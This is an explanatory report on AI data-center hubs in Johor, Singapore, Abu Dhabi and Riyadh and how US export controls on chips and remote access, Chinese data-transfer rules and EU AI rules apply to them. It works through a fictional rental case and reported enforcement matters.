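# AI computing hubs in Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf under US, Chinese and EU rules

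## What a compute hub is and why three sets of rules reach it

A compute hub is a country outside the United States and China that hosts large AI data centers serving mostly foreign customers. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and it usually comes from thousands of linked chips in one data center. Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are all hubs. In November 2026 data centers in Southeast Asia were renting US-designed chips, over the network, to Chinese companies that could not have imported the most advanced of those chips themselves. On November 19 a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, came into force. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits such rentals and adds license requirements for chips going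 to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

Chinese law can also apply to the same rented chips because the customer is Chinese, and EU law can apply if the customer sells the finished model in Europe. Following a chip from its designer to its user shows how it can fall under three governments' rules.

### How rented computing reaches a customer

Five kinds of company usually take part. A chip designer, most often Nvidia of California, pays a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips. A server maker mounts the chips in servers, typically eight to a server. A data center owner provides the building, the grid connection and the cooling. A cloud operator buys or leases the servers, installs them there and rents out time on them. The customer can log in from anywhere and runs its own software.

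Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, as Amazon and Microsoft do when they own a building and run the cloud service inside it. But often the five roles belong to five companies in five countries. A Taiwanese firm can build a Californian company's chips into servers, which then go into a Singapore company's hall in the Malaysian state of Johor. A Malaysian operator can then rent those servers to a customer in China.

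Even the nationality of a single link can be hard to state. DayOne, which builds data centers in Johor, is based in Singapore. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that seven banks lent it 15 billion ringgit (about $3.7 billion) in October 2026, on top of the same sum in 2025. But according to *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, DayOne began as a spin-off from the Chinese data center company GDS. The same article describes Bridge Data Centres, another Johor builder, as the overseas arm of the Chinese firm Chindata. Bridge's backer is the US private equity firm Bain Capital. A regulator deciding whether a company is "Chinese" has to choose whether to look at its registration, head office, founders or shareholders, which give different answers.

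A chip, its owner and its user can therefore be in three different countries. The best-known case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents Chinese firms computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US and Singapore authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips, that is, moved them to a place or user that their export terms do not allow, such as China. Rented chips stay in their data centers, and until recently US rules dealt far more directly with diversion than with rental.

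Customs papers list a server's seller, buyer and destination, but not who logs in to it later. The cloud operator knows its direct customers but may not know whether they rent the computing time to others. The chip designer knows less, but it has some leverage over operators because they return to it for each new generation of chips. Nvidia has used that leverage. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota, which would limit Chinese customers to a minority share.

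### Why the hubs grew, and how large they are

Singapore was the region's hub long before AI became the main use for new data centers. Many of the submarine cables that link East Asia, India and Europe come ashore there. A decade of building strained its land, water and electricity, and from 2019 to 2022 the government stopped approving new data centers. Johor, across a narrow strait, took most of the overflow. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, puts that overflow at $35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba all invested in Johor.

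The price gap explains much of this. Huxiu reports that land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth of what it costs in Singapore, and electricity about half. The two city centers are some 30 kilometers apart, so a server in Johor can use Singapore's cables with only a fraction of a millisecond of added delay. Singapore has since resumed adding capacity, but only in small amounts. In August 2026 it released 200 megawatts (MW), far less than companies had applied for. Huxiu reads this as a deliberate division of labor in which Singapore sends energy-intensive work across the strait and keeps its pricing power.

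AI has made cheap electricity more important. A data center that serves web pages or payments should be near its users, but AI models can be trained almost anywhere with enough power. In PRC Magazine's *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion*, an executive of the property firm CBRE says that for the newer companies that rent out AI chips, access to power increasingly outweighs the traditional advantages of location. Construction in Johor is also fast. Chinese-backed developers there prefabricate much of the equipment and finish a site in 8 to 12 months, against 24 to 36 for American and European competitors, according to Huxiu. The wait for large transformers, 29 to 48 months, now limits new sites more than construction time does.

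Chinese demand also contributed to Johor's growth. In October 2022 the United States began to bar Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips. Those companies reportedly turned to Southeast Asia, where they could rent the same hardware legally (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Chinese demand cannot fully explain the growth, because Singapore's pause began three years before the chip controls and American cloud companies were also building in Johor.

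Gulf hubs rely mainly on cheap energy, empty land and state money. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025, and the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala holds a stake in the AI group G42. Gulf governments can pay for data centers ahead of demand, which a private developer with bank loans usually cannot do.

The property consultancy Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) allows a comparison by live IT capacity, the electrical power available to working computers, measured in megawatts (MW).

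| Location | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,110 | 1,126 | 1,154 |
| Johor | 872 | 1,152 | 1,740 |
| Abu Dhabi | 434 | 798 | 1,117 |
| Riyadh | 79 | 293 | 617 |
| World | 59,962 | 73,631 | 93,052 |

On these forecasts, Johor overtakes Singapore during 2026 and Riyadh's capacity grows almost eightfold in two years. The four places together still hold under 5% of the world's capacity in 2026, and less than half as much as Ashburn, Virginia, the largest cluster. The figures cover all data centers, including those that only store files or run online shops, so they don't show how many AI chips each place has.

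Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot, so it matters what each one measures. Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asia has about half of the capacity under construction in Asia Pacific, led by Malaysia and Thailand. Huxiu reports the firm's figures for Johor in the first half of 2026 as 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. Johor's vacancy rate is 0.7%, against 4.9% in Singapore. Estimates of Singapore's live capacity run from about 1,000 MW (Cushman & Wakefield) through 1,460 MW (the research firm BMI) to nearly 2,000 MW (Goldman Sachs), so it is hard to name the month in which Johor passes Singapore.

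Official Malaysian figures are much larger because they count approved power rather than power in use. A minister told reporters in November that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, Mustaffa reports. According to Huxiu, the state utility, Tenaga Nasional, had approved 59 projects totaling 8,300 MW and connected 4,500 MW, but the actual load was 1,054 MW. Using approved figures to estimate Malaysia's computing power would therefore overstate it several times over.

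### The terms of US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on sensitive commercial goods, still apply to an item after it has left the country. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another (for example, from Singapore to Malaysia), and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use inside one foreign country. If a Johor operator sells its servers to another company in the same building, that is an in-country transfer, even if the servers stay where they are.

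Any of the three may need a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, depending on the type of item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. BIS sorts items by classification number, and the relevant ones here are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. A license requirement is not a ban in itself. BIS may approve most applications of one kind, judge another kind case by case and refuse nearly all of a third. Certain sales qualify for a license exception and need no application.

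BIS sorts destination countries into Country Groups, each with a letter and a number. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise national security and missile concerns. A:5 holds the most trusted partners. A country's group can change quickly. Washington moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 in the summer of 2026, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the D groups that trigger chip licenses, so BIS had to add them by name in November, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

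Since 2023 a seller has also needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the delivery address is in Johor. BIS (2026) restated this headquarters rule in guidance of May 31. Separately, the Entity List names foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a license, which BIS usually refuses. On November 24, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list.

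To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations as at 16 bits, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same TPP. A designer therefore cannot get under a limit by quoting speed at a different precision. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which deals with sales to China, uses a TPP of 21,000 per chip as one of its dividing lines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule instead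 adds up the TPP that a data center supplies to customers with parent companies in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and sets the threshold at 12 million.

The foreign direct product rule can apply the EAR to a chip that has never been in the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, a Taiwanese firm may build it into a server, and the server may go straight to Malaysia. The rule covers an item made abroad if it passes two tests. First, the item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The second test concerns where the item is going or who will get it. Advanced AI chips almost always pass the first test, because chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines. The second test excludes almost none of these chips, because the rule applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster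 notes that BIS kept that scope in November. BIS has written several rules of this type for different goods, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more.

So a server in Johor remains subject to US rules, and each later sale or change of use can require a new license. Renting was a gap in these rules because a customer who logs in from abroad receives no goods, so nothing is exported in the ordinary sense. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, made this argument for a bill on remote access that the House of Representatives has since passed, ABC News reports. The November rule addresses the gap by regulating the chip's delivery to the data center according to whom the data center will serve.

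### What each government wants, and an example

The US government wants to control who uses the chips. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The Chinese government wants to control what happens to data from China and Chinese companies' technology once they go abroad, and how those companies respond to foreign sanctions. The EU wants all general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) on sale in Europe to meet the same documentation, copyright and safety duties, wherever they were trained.

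We will test each body of law on a fictional case. An operator in Johor owns 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips and rents all of them to a firm whose parent company is in Beijing. The firm's engineers, who work in China, send training data to Johor over the network, train a large language model on the chips and copy the finished model out. The firm then sells access to the model to customers in Germany. The chips stay in their racks throughout, and the operator remains their legal owner.

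The installation is physically small. Its 2,048 chips fill 256 servers, which draw about 2.6 MW at about 10 kilowatts each, or less than a quarter of 1% of Johor's working capacity. It is larger when measured in TPP, the unit BIS uses, because the chips have about 15,800 TPP each, or 32.4 million in total.

Changing the facts of the example shows roughly what each law depends on. If the parent were in Tokyo and the data came from Japan, there would be little basis for applying China's rules, and the US limit on remote access would not apply, although the operator would still need a license to bring new chips into Malaysia. If the hall were in Abu Dhabi, the license requirement for Malaysia would not apply, but the remote access limit still would, because it covers data centers anywhere. If the firm kept its model off the European market, the EU's rules for such models would no longer apply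 to it, but the US and Chinese rules would apply as before.

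## The US rules on chips and remote access

For nearly eighteen years, BIS held that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power. In November 2026 it narrowed that position but did not abandon it, so the history still matters for determining which rentals need a license.

### From the 2009 cloud opinion to the headquarters rule

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer on how its rules apply to particular facts, about grid and cloud computing. It concluded that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a provider that lets customers run calculations on its machines gives them none of these. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software in much the same way.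 A company could let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

The United States began to restrict AI chips on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on advanced chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. The controls also cut off China's indirect access through foreign manufacturers. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal account of the measures, notes that China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

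The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were as fast as the originals but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS responded by replacing the link-speed test with limits based on TPP and on TPP per square millimeter of chip area. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, noted that BIS was refining the 2022 controls partly in response to public comments (SIA 2024).

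The October 2023 rule also introduced the headquarters rule. Until then, a Chinese company could have its Singapore subsidiary order chips for a data hall in Johor, because neither Singapore nor Malaysia was a restricted destination. Afterwards, the supplier needed a license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent was in China. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy the same chips without a license, and the 2009 opinion allowed it to rent them to that subsidiary.

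Chinese companies had already used this route. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek used cloud providers to reach Nvidia's A100 chips while it was on the Entity List. BIS knew of the problem and asked for public comments on cloud access in its 2023 rule, but did not restrict it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the doubt it left

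In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, but eased the requirement by tier. Eighteen close partners could import almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. Everyone else, including all four hubs, faced a national ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, with more allowed for data centers that BIS had vetted. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced closed AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but most companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

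Industry opposed the rule from the start. In comments filed in April, SIA (2025) complained that the government had developed the rule without formal industry consultation and had calibrated it badly. SIA rejected the assurance that most AI technology would be unaffected, and warned that the rule put US leadership at risk. Partner governments also protested. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

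The replacement took eighteen months. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The Diffusion Rule had also written some earlier BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster explains that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

On the same day in May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might already need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for parties based in D:5 countries, where the models would serve weapons programs or military intelligence. Under this warning, some of a Johor operator's rentals in the summer of 2025 might be violations, even though an opinion held that renting was not an export.

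BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 clarified that the headquarters rule still applied, regardless of the Diffusion Rule's status. Until the November rule, in Wiley's interpretation, US controls did not stop a data center from renting remote access to customers in restricted countries.

### The limit on remote access, clause by clause

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to issue it without first asking for comments. The rule is "interim final", which means that it binds companies immediately but the agency may revise it after reading their comments. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

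The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, ABC News reported. The authorship matters because BIS has to interpret and enforce a text that other departments drafted.

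The central clause is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies with a head office or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

The license applies to the chip, not to logging in, so the 2009 opinion can survive in part. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it. Chips inside the United States appear to fall outside the new section, because installing a chip in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips there would still have to consider other rules.

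The TPP limit applies to the total an operator supplies to Chinese customers, so two customers with 500 H100s each would put it over the limit, though neither would alone. The total also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator has four unlinked halls, each renting 500 H100s to Chinese customers, each hall supplies about 7.9 million TPP and stays under the limit. If the operator links the halls so that they work as one, they supply 31.6 million and exceed it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest.

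Chips are counted per data center, not per customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators without taking any of them over the limit. This would be a poor substitute for 3,500 chips in one place for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work nearly as well for answering users' questions with a finished model, since each question can go to a different site.

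**Changes of use.** A data center may start out serving Japanese banks and later take on a Chinese AI company. If that pushes its Chinese-owned customers past the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license, because the change counts as an in-country transfer even though no chip has moved. This applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale, as when a company buys a used server hall in Johor.

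A person must have "knowledge" to violate the section, but US export law defines the word broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect owners. An operator that rents to a new Singapore company without ever asking who owns it would therefore have difficulty claiming ignorance. A server maker that sold to the same operator months earlier, with no sign of Chinese customers, is in a much better position, because the test is what each party knew at the time of its own transaction.

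Under the *de minimis* rule, foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled US content normally fall outside the EAR. Sellers cannot use that rule here if they know of the prohibited use, so building a covered US chip into a Taiwanese server does not take the server outside the EAR.

**Recommender systems.** BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it says they do not pose the same threat. The distinction is clear in the rule but harder to apply in a data center, because a recommender and a language model can run on the same servers and the customer can switch between them with no visible change. An operator that relies on the exemption needs some way to learn what its customer is running, but may have only a contract term to rely on.

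Data centers that were already supplying Chinese-owned customers above the threshold before the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would affect a company's future chip purchases rather than the chips it already owns, so an operator that plans to buy newer chips every two or three years has more to lose than one that plans to run its current servers until they wear out. Goods already on the way when the rule took effect had a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

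### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The H100 makes a convenient yardstick, though its published figures contain a trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS counts the speed without that shortcut, which is why the chip's TPP is about 15,800 and not twice that. The threshold is therefore:

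12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which draw roughly a megawatt. The example data center's 32.4 million TPP is 2.7 times the threshold.

The count is lower for a newer chip. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the shortcut, for a TPP of 36,000. An operator passes the threshold with 334 of them, or 42 servers. If the Johor operator replaced its 2,048 H100s with the same number of B200s, it would have about six times the threshold. BIS set the threshold by computing power rather than number of chips, so each new generation reaches it with fewer machines and less electricity. Building size will therefore become a less useful sign for inspectors.

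The most computing power a Chinese company can rent from one data center without triggering the rule is 12 million TPP, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. Training runs usually get well under half of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of peak, a year of nonstop training would yield about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the 10²⁵ above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company could therefore still train a serious model under the US threshold, but slowly. The 2,048 chips in the example would reach 10²⁵ operations in under five months.

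The operator in the example has until February 17 to obtain a license for its Beijing-owned customer. It could instead cut that customer to 94 servers, the most that stays under the threshold, and find other customers for the remaining 162. It could also split the chips among three unlinked halls of about 85 servers each, which would keep every hall below the threshold. But the customer could then no longer train one model on all 2,048 chips as a single machine, which was the reason for renting them together. The recommender exemption doesn't apply, since the customer is training a language model.

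The customer may still copy the finished model's weights from Johor to Beijing. The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so copying them needs no license under that control.

### Licenses for five countries

The second main part of the rule restricts chips by destination, whoever uses them. A license is now required to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored the older license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement had replaced. Shipments to Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4, therefore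 need licenses too, while the UAE left that group in July.

Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centers in Johor, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply and wait. BIS says the exemption protects against diversion, and it may well do so, since a large American company has more to lose from a smuggling case than a small reseller does. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local ones in all five markets.

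The exemption doesn't cover the limit on remote access. An American company that wants to rent 2,048 new H100s in Johor to a Chinese AI developer needs the same license under § 744.24 as anyone else.

A smaller change affects chip designers. Factories and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show that a chip is not restricted when its designer is in a country that needs a license. Singapore and Malaysia are now among those countries, so their chip designers could find it harder to get their products made, even if they have nothing to do with data centers.

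BIS has also threatened governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and that they may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export control system. Foreign companies and people involved in evasion could be put on the Entity List or temporarily banned. An import restriction would hurt Malaysian exporters of goods that have no connection with AI, which gives the Malaysian government its own reason to police data centers. Nobody has tested whether Washington would impose such a restriction on a trading partner over one operator's customers.

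### What Chinese companies may still buy

While BIS was moving against rentals, it had eased one kind of direct sale. In January 2026 it changed its policy on exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, is within both limits. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers buy.

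| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | Sale to a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | case by case |
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | case by case |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | presumption of denial |

Together, the November rule and the January policy produce some strange results, and the most powerful chips are not always the hardest to reach. A Chinese company may apply to import H200s into its own building in Beijing, where US officials would find it hard to see how it uses them. If it wants to rent more than 760 H200s in Johor, where US officials can at least send an inspector with Malaysian consent, the operator also needs a license, and BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case. BIS is more lenient about remote access to the B200 than about shipping it to China. It presumes that it will deny a license to ship a B200 to Beijing,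 but it will consider case by case an application to serve the same Beijing company from B200s abroad.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticizes the H200 policy for adding to the supply of high-end chips that China could not otherwise get, and for creating ambiguity and enforcement problems. It also describes renting over the cloud as the easiest option for companies that cannot import chips. Both criticisms suggest that controls on one route to advanced computing are less effective when another stays open.

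In September 2025 BIS also adopted the affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Before this, a listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary and buy through it, and suppliers only had to check buyers' names against the list. The Chinese government objected strongly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. The rule was to return on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted again.

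For hubs, the affiliates rule mostly restricts purchases. If the Beijing parent in the example were on the Entity List, the rule would bar its half-owned Singapore subsidiary from buying servers. It would restrict a subsidiary that only rents them much less, since a tenant receives no goods. The November rule covers the tenant because of where its parent is located, so it applies whether or not anyone is on a list.

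### Objections to the November rule

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In a statement headed *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the rule shows that the United States is serious about closing loopholes China has exploited for years. Critics make several separate complaints, some much stronger than others.

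The most familiar objection is that if hub operators can't get American chips, or can't use them for Chinese customers, they will buy Chinese ones, and American suppliers will lose both the sale and their influence. SIA made a version of this argument against the Diffusion Rule. I think it is a weak, or at least incomplete, argument against the limit on remote access.

The limit is meant to deny Chinese developers computing power, so losing them as customers is intended. Its effect depends largely on how good the Chinese alternatives are. In 2022 China had no equal substitute for the best American chips, but that was four years ago, and the controls gave Chinese chip makers a protected home market.

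The same complaint is stronger against the five-country requirement. A Brazilian university or an Indonesian bank with no Chinese connection now depends on a license for its supplier's next shipment, and it may prefer a seller that doesn't need US approval. BIS can reply that the requirement is far narrower than the Diffusion Rule, because it covers five named countries instead of the whole world and sets no national ceilings. How much harm the requirement does will depend on how quickly BIS handles applications.

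Lawyers have also objected to how the rule treats past deployments. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those deployments already needed licenses, operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may face penalties for business that they thought lawful. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones and can cite its May 2025 warning, but that warning concerned weapons and military intelligence, not ordinary commercial chatbots. The 90-day period also lets operators apply to continue the services, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they were illegal all along. Based on the published history, the operators seem to have the better argument, at least where they had no sign of military use.

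Enforcement is the hardest problem. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the viability of proposals to control cloud access would depend on the scope of the restrictions and how technically robust their enforcement was. Operators would have to check customers much as banks do, but they often can't see what a customer computes, whereas a bank can see the payments it handles. Chinese companies also have experience with intermediaries. CSIS mentions accusations that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, used them to buy banned components.

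The drafters put the burden on the companies. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, operators must look into ownership, and those who evade the rule risk losing their supply of new chips. This could work well on large operators, which have reputations, lenders and a standing relationship with Nvidia to protect, but it will work less well on a shell company set up for a single deal.

### What Congress may add

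Some members of Congress want the power over remote access written into statute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then require a license without finding a delivery or a change of use, so its authority would cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such sweeping authority over a service that crosses borders.

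The annual defense bill is moving faster. Lawmakers often attach other legislation to it because Congress passes one every year. In July they moved to add three export control measures, and Beijing denounced the plan (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting).

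The main proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For the B200, that would turn BIS's presumption of denial into a ban that the administration could not lift on its own. H200 sales could apparently continue case by case. Other proposals in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to catch diversion, and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chip makers, ABC News reported. Tracking would matter most to the hubs, because it could show whether a server sold to Johor is still there, though not who is logged in to it. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

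## Chinese rules on data, technology and foreign sanctions

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* in the Wall Street Journal (Huang and Lin, 2025). The engineers used the data to train a model on the servers and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. At the usual eight chips per server, the developer had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than the example data center.

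The company flew the drives because its engineers thought sending the data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about a week at a steady gigabit per second and about 74 days at a tenth of that speed, so the estimate implies a slow line out of China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* interprets the figure as 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all, which would take more than a year at a gigabit per second. But the Journal's wording gives 80 terabytes as the total, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary size.

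The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The year before, they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage. In July 2024 the developer had rented from the same data center through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. That structure would make no legal difference under the November 2026 rule, which depends on who the ultimate parent is, but it could still make the parent harder to find. Malaysia's government said at the time that it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

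Huang and Lin do not mention Chinese data law as a reason for the trip, and carrying the drives in a suitcase would not have helped the company avoid it. The Data Security Law covers any record "in electronic or other form", as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), and it regulates providing data as well as transmitting it, so it applies to carrying data on a drive as well as uploading it.

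### What data may leave China

China's data rules depend mostly on what the data contains, whereas the US rules depend mostly on who will use a chip. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers information about identifiable people, and the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers "important data". Sabio (2024), in *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, translates the current definition, which covers data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. A map of power stations might qualify, but a collection of novels would not.

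The definition is vague, and a company can't easily tell whether its own data meets it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, eased this problem in March 2024 with the provisions that Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translates. Companies must still try to identify important data. But unless an authority has told a company that its data is important, or has announced this publicly, the company need not apply for an assessment on that ground. The provisions also set the thresholds for personal information:

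| What a company sends abroad | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Neither personal information nor important data | Nothing |
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No filing |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or a certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A security assessment |
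| Important data, in any amount | A security assessment |

Starting on January 1 each year, companies count the people whose data they send abroad. Sensitive information includes health records, financial accounts, biometric data and people's movements. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules and generally need an assessment to send any personal information abroad. Some transfers, such as those for hotel bookings and payroll, are exempt, and free trade zones may publish shorter lists of restricted data. A company with nothing to file must still inform people, obtain their consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on their privacy.

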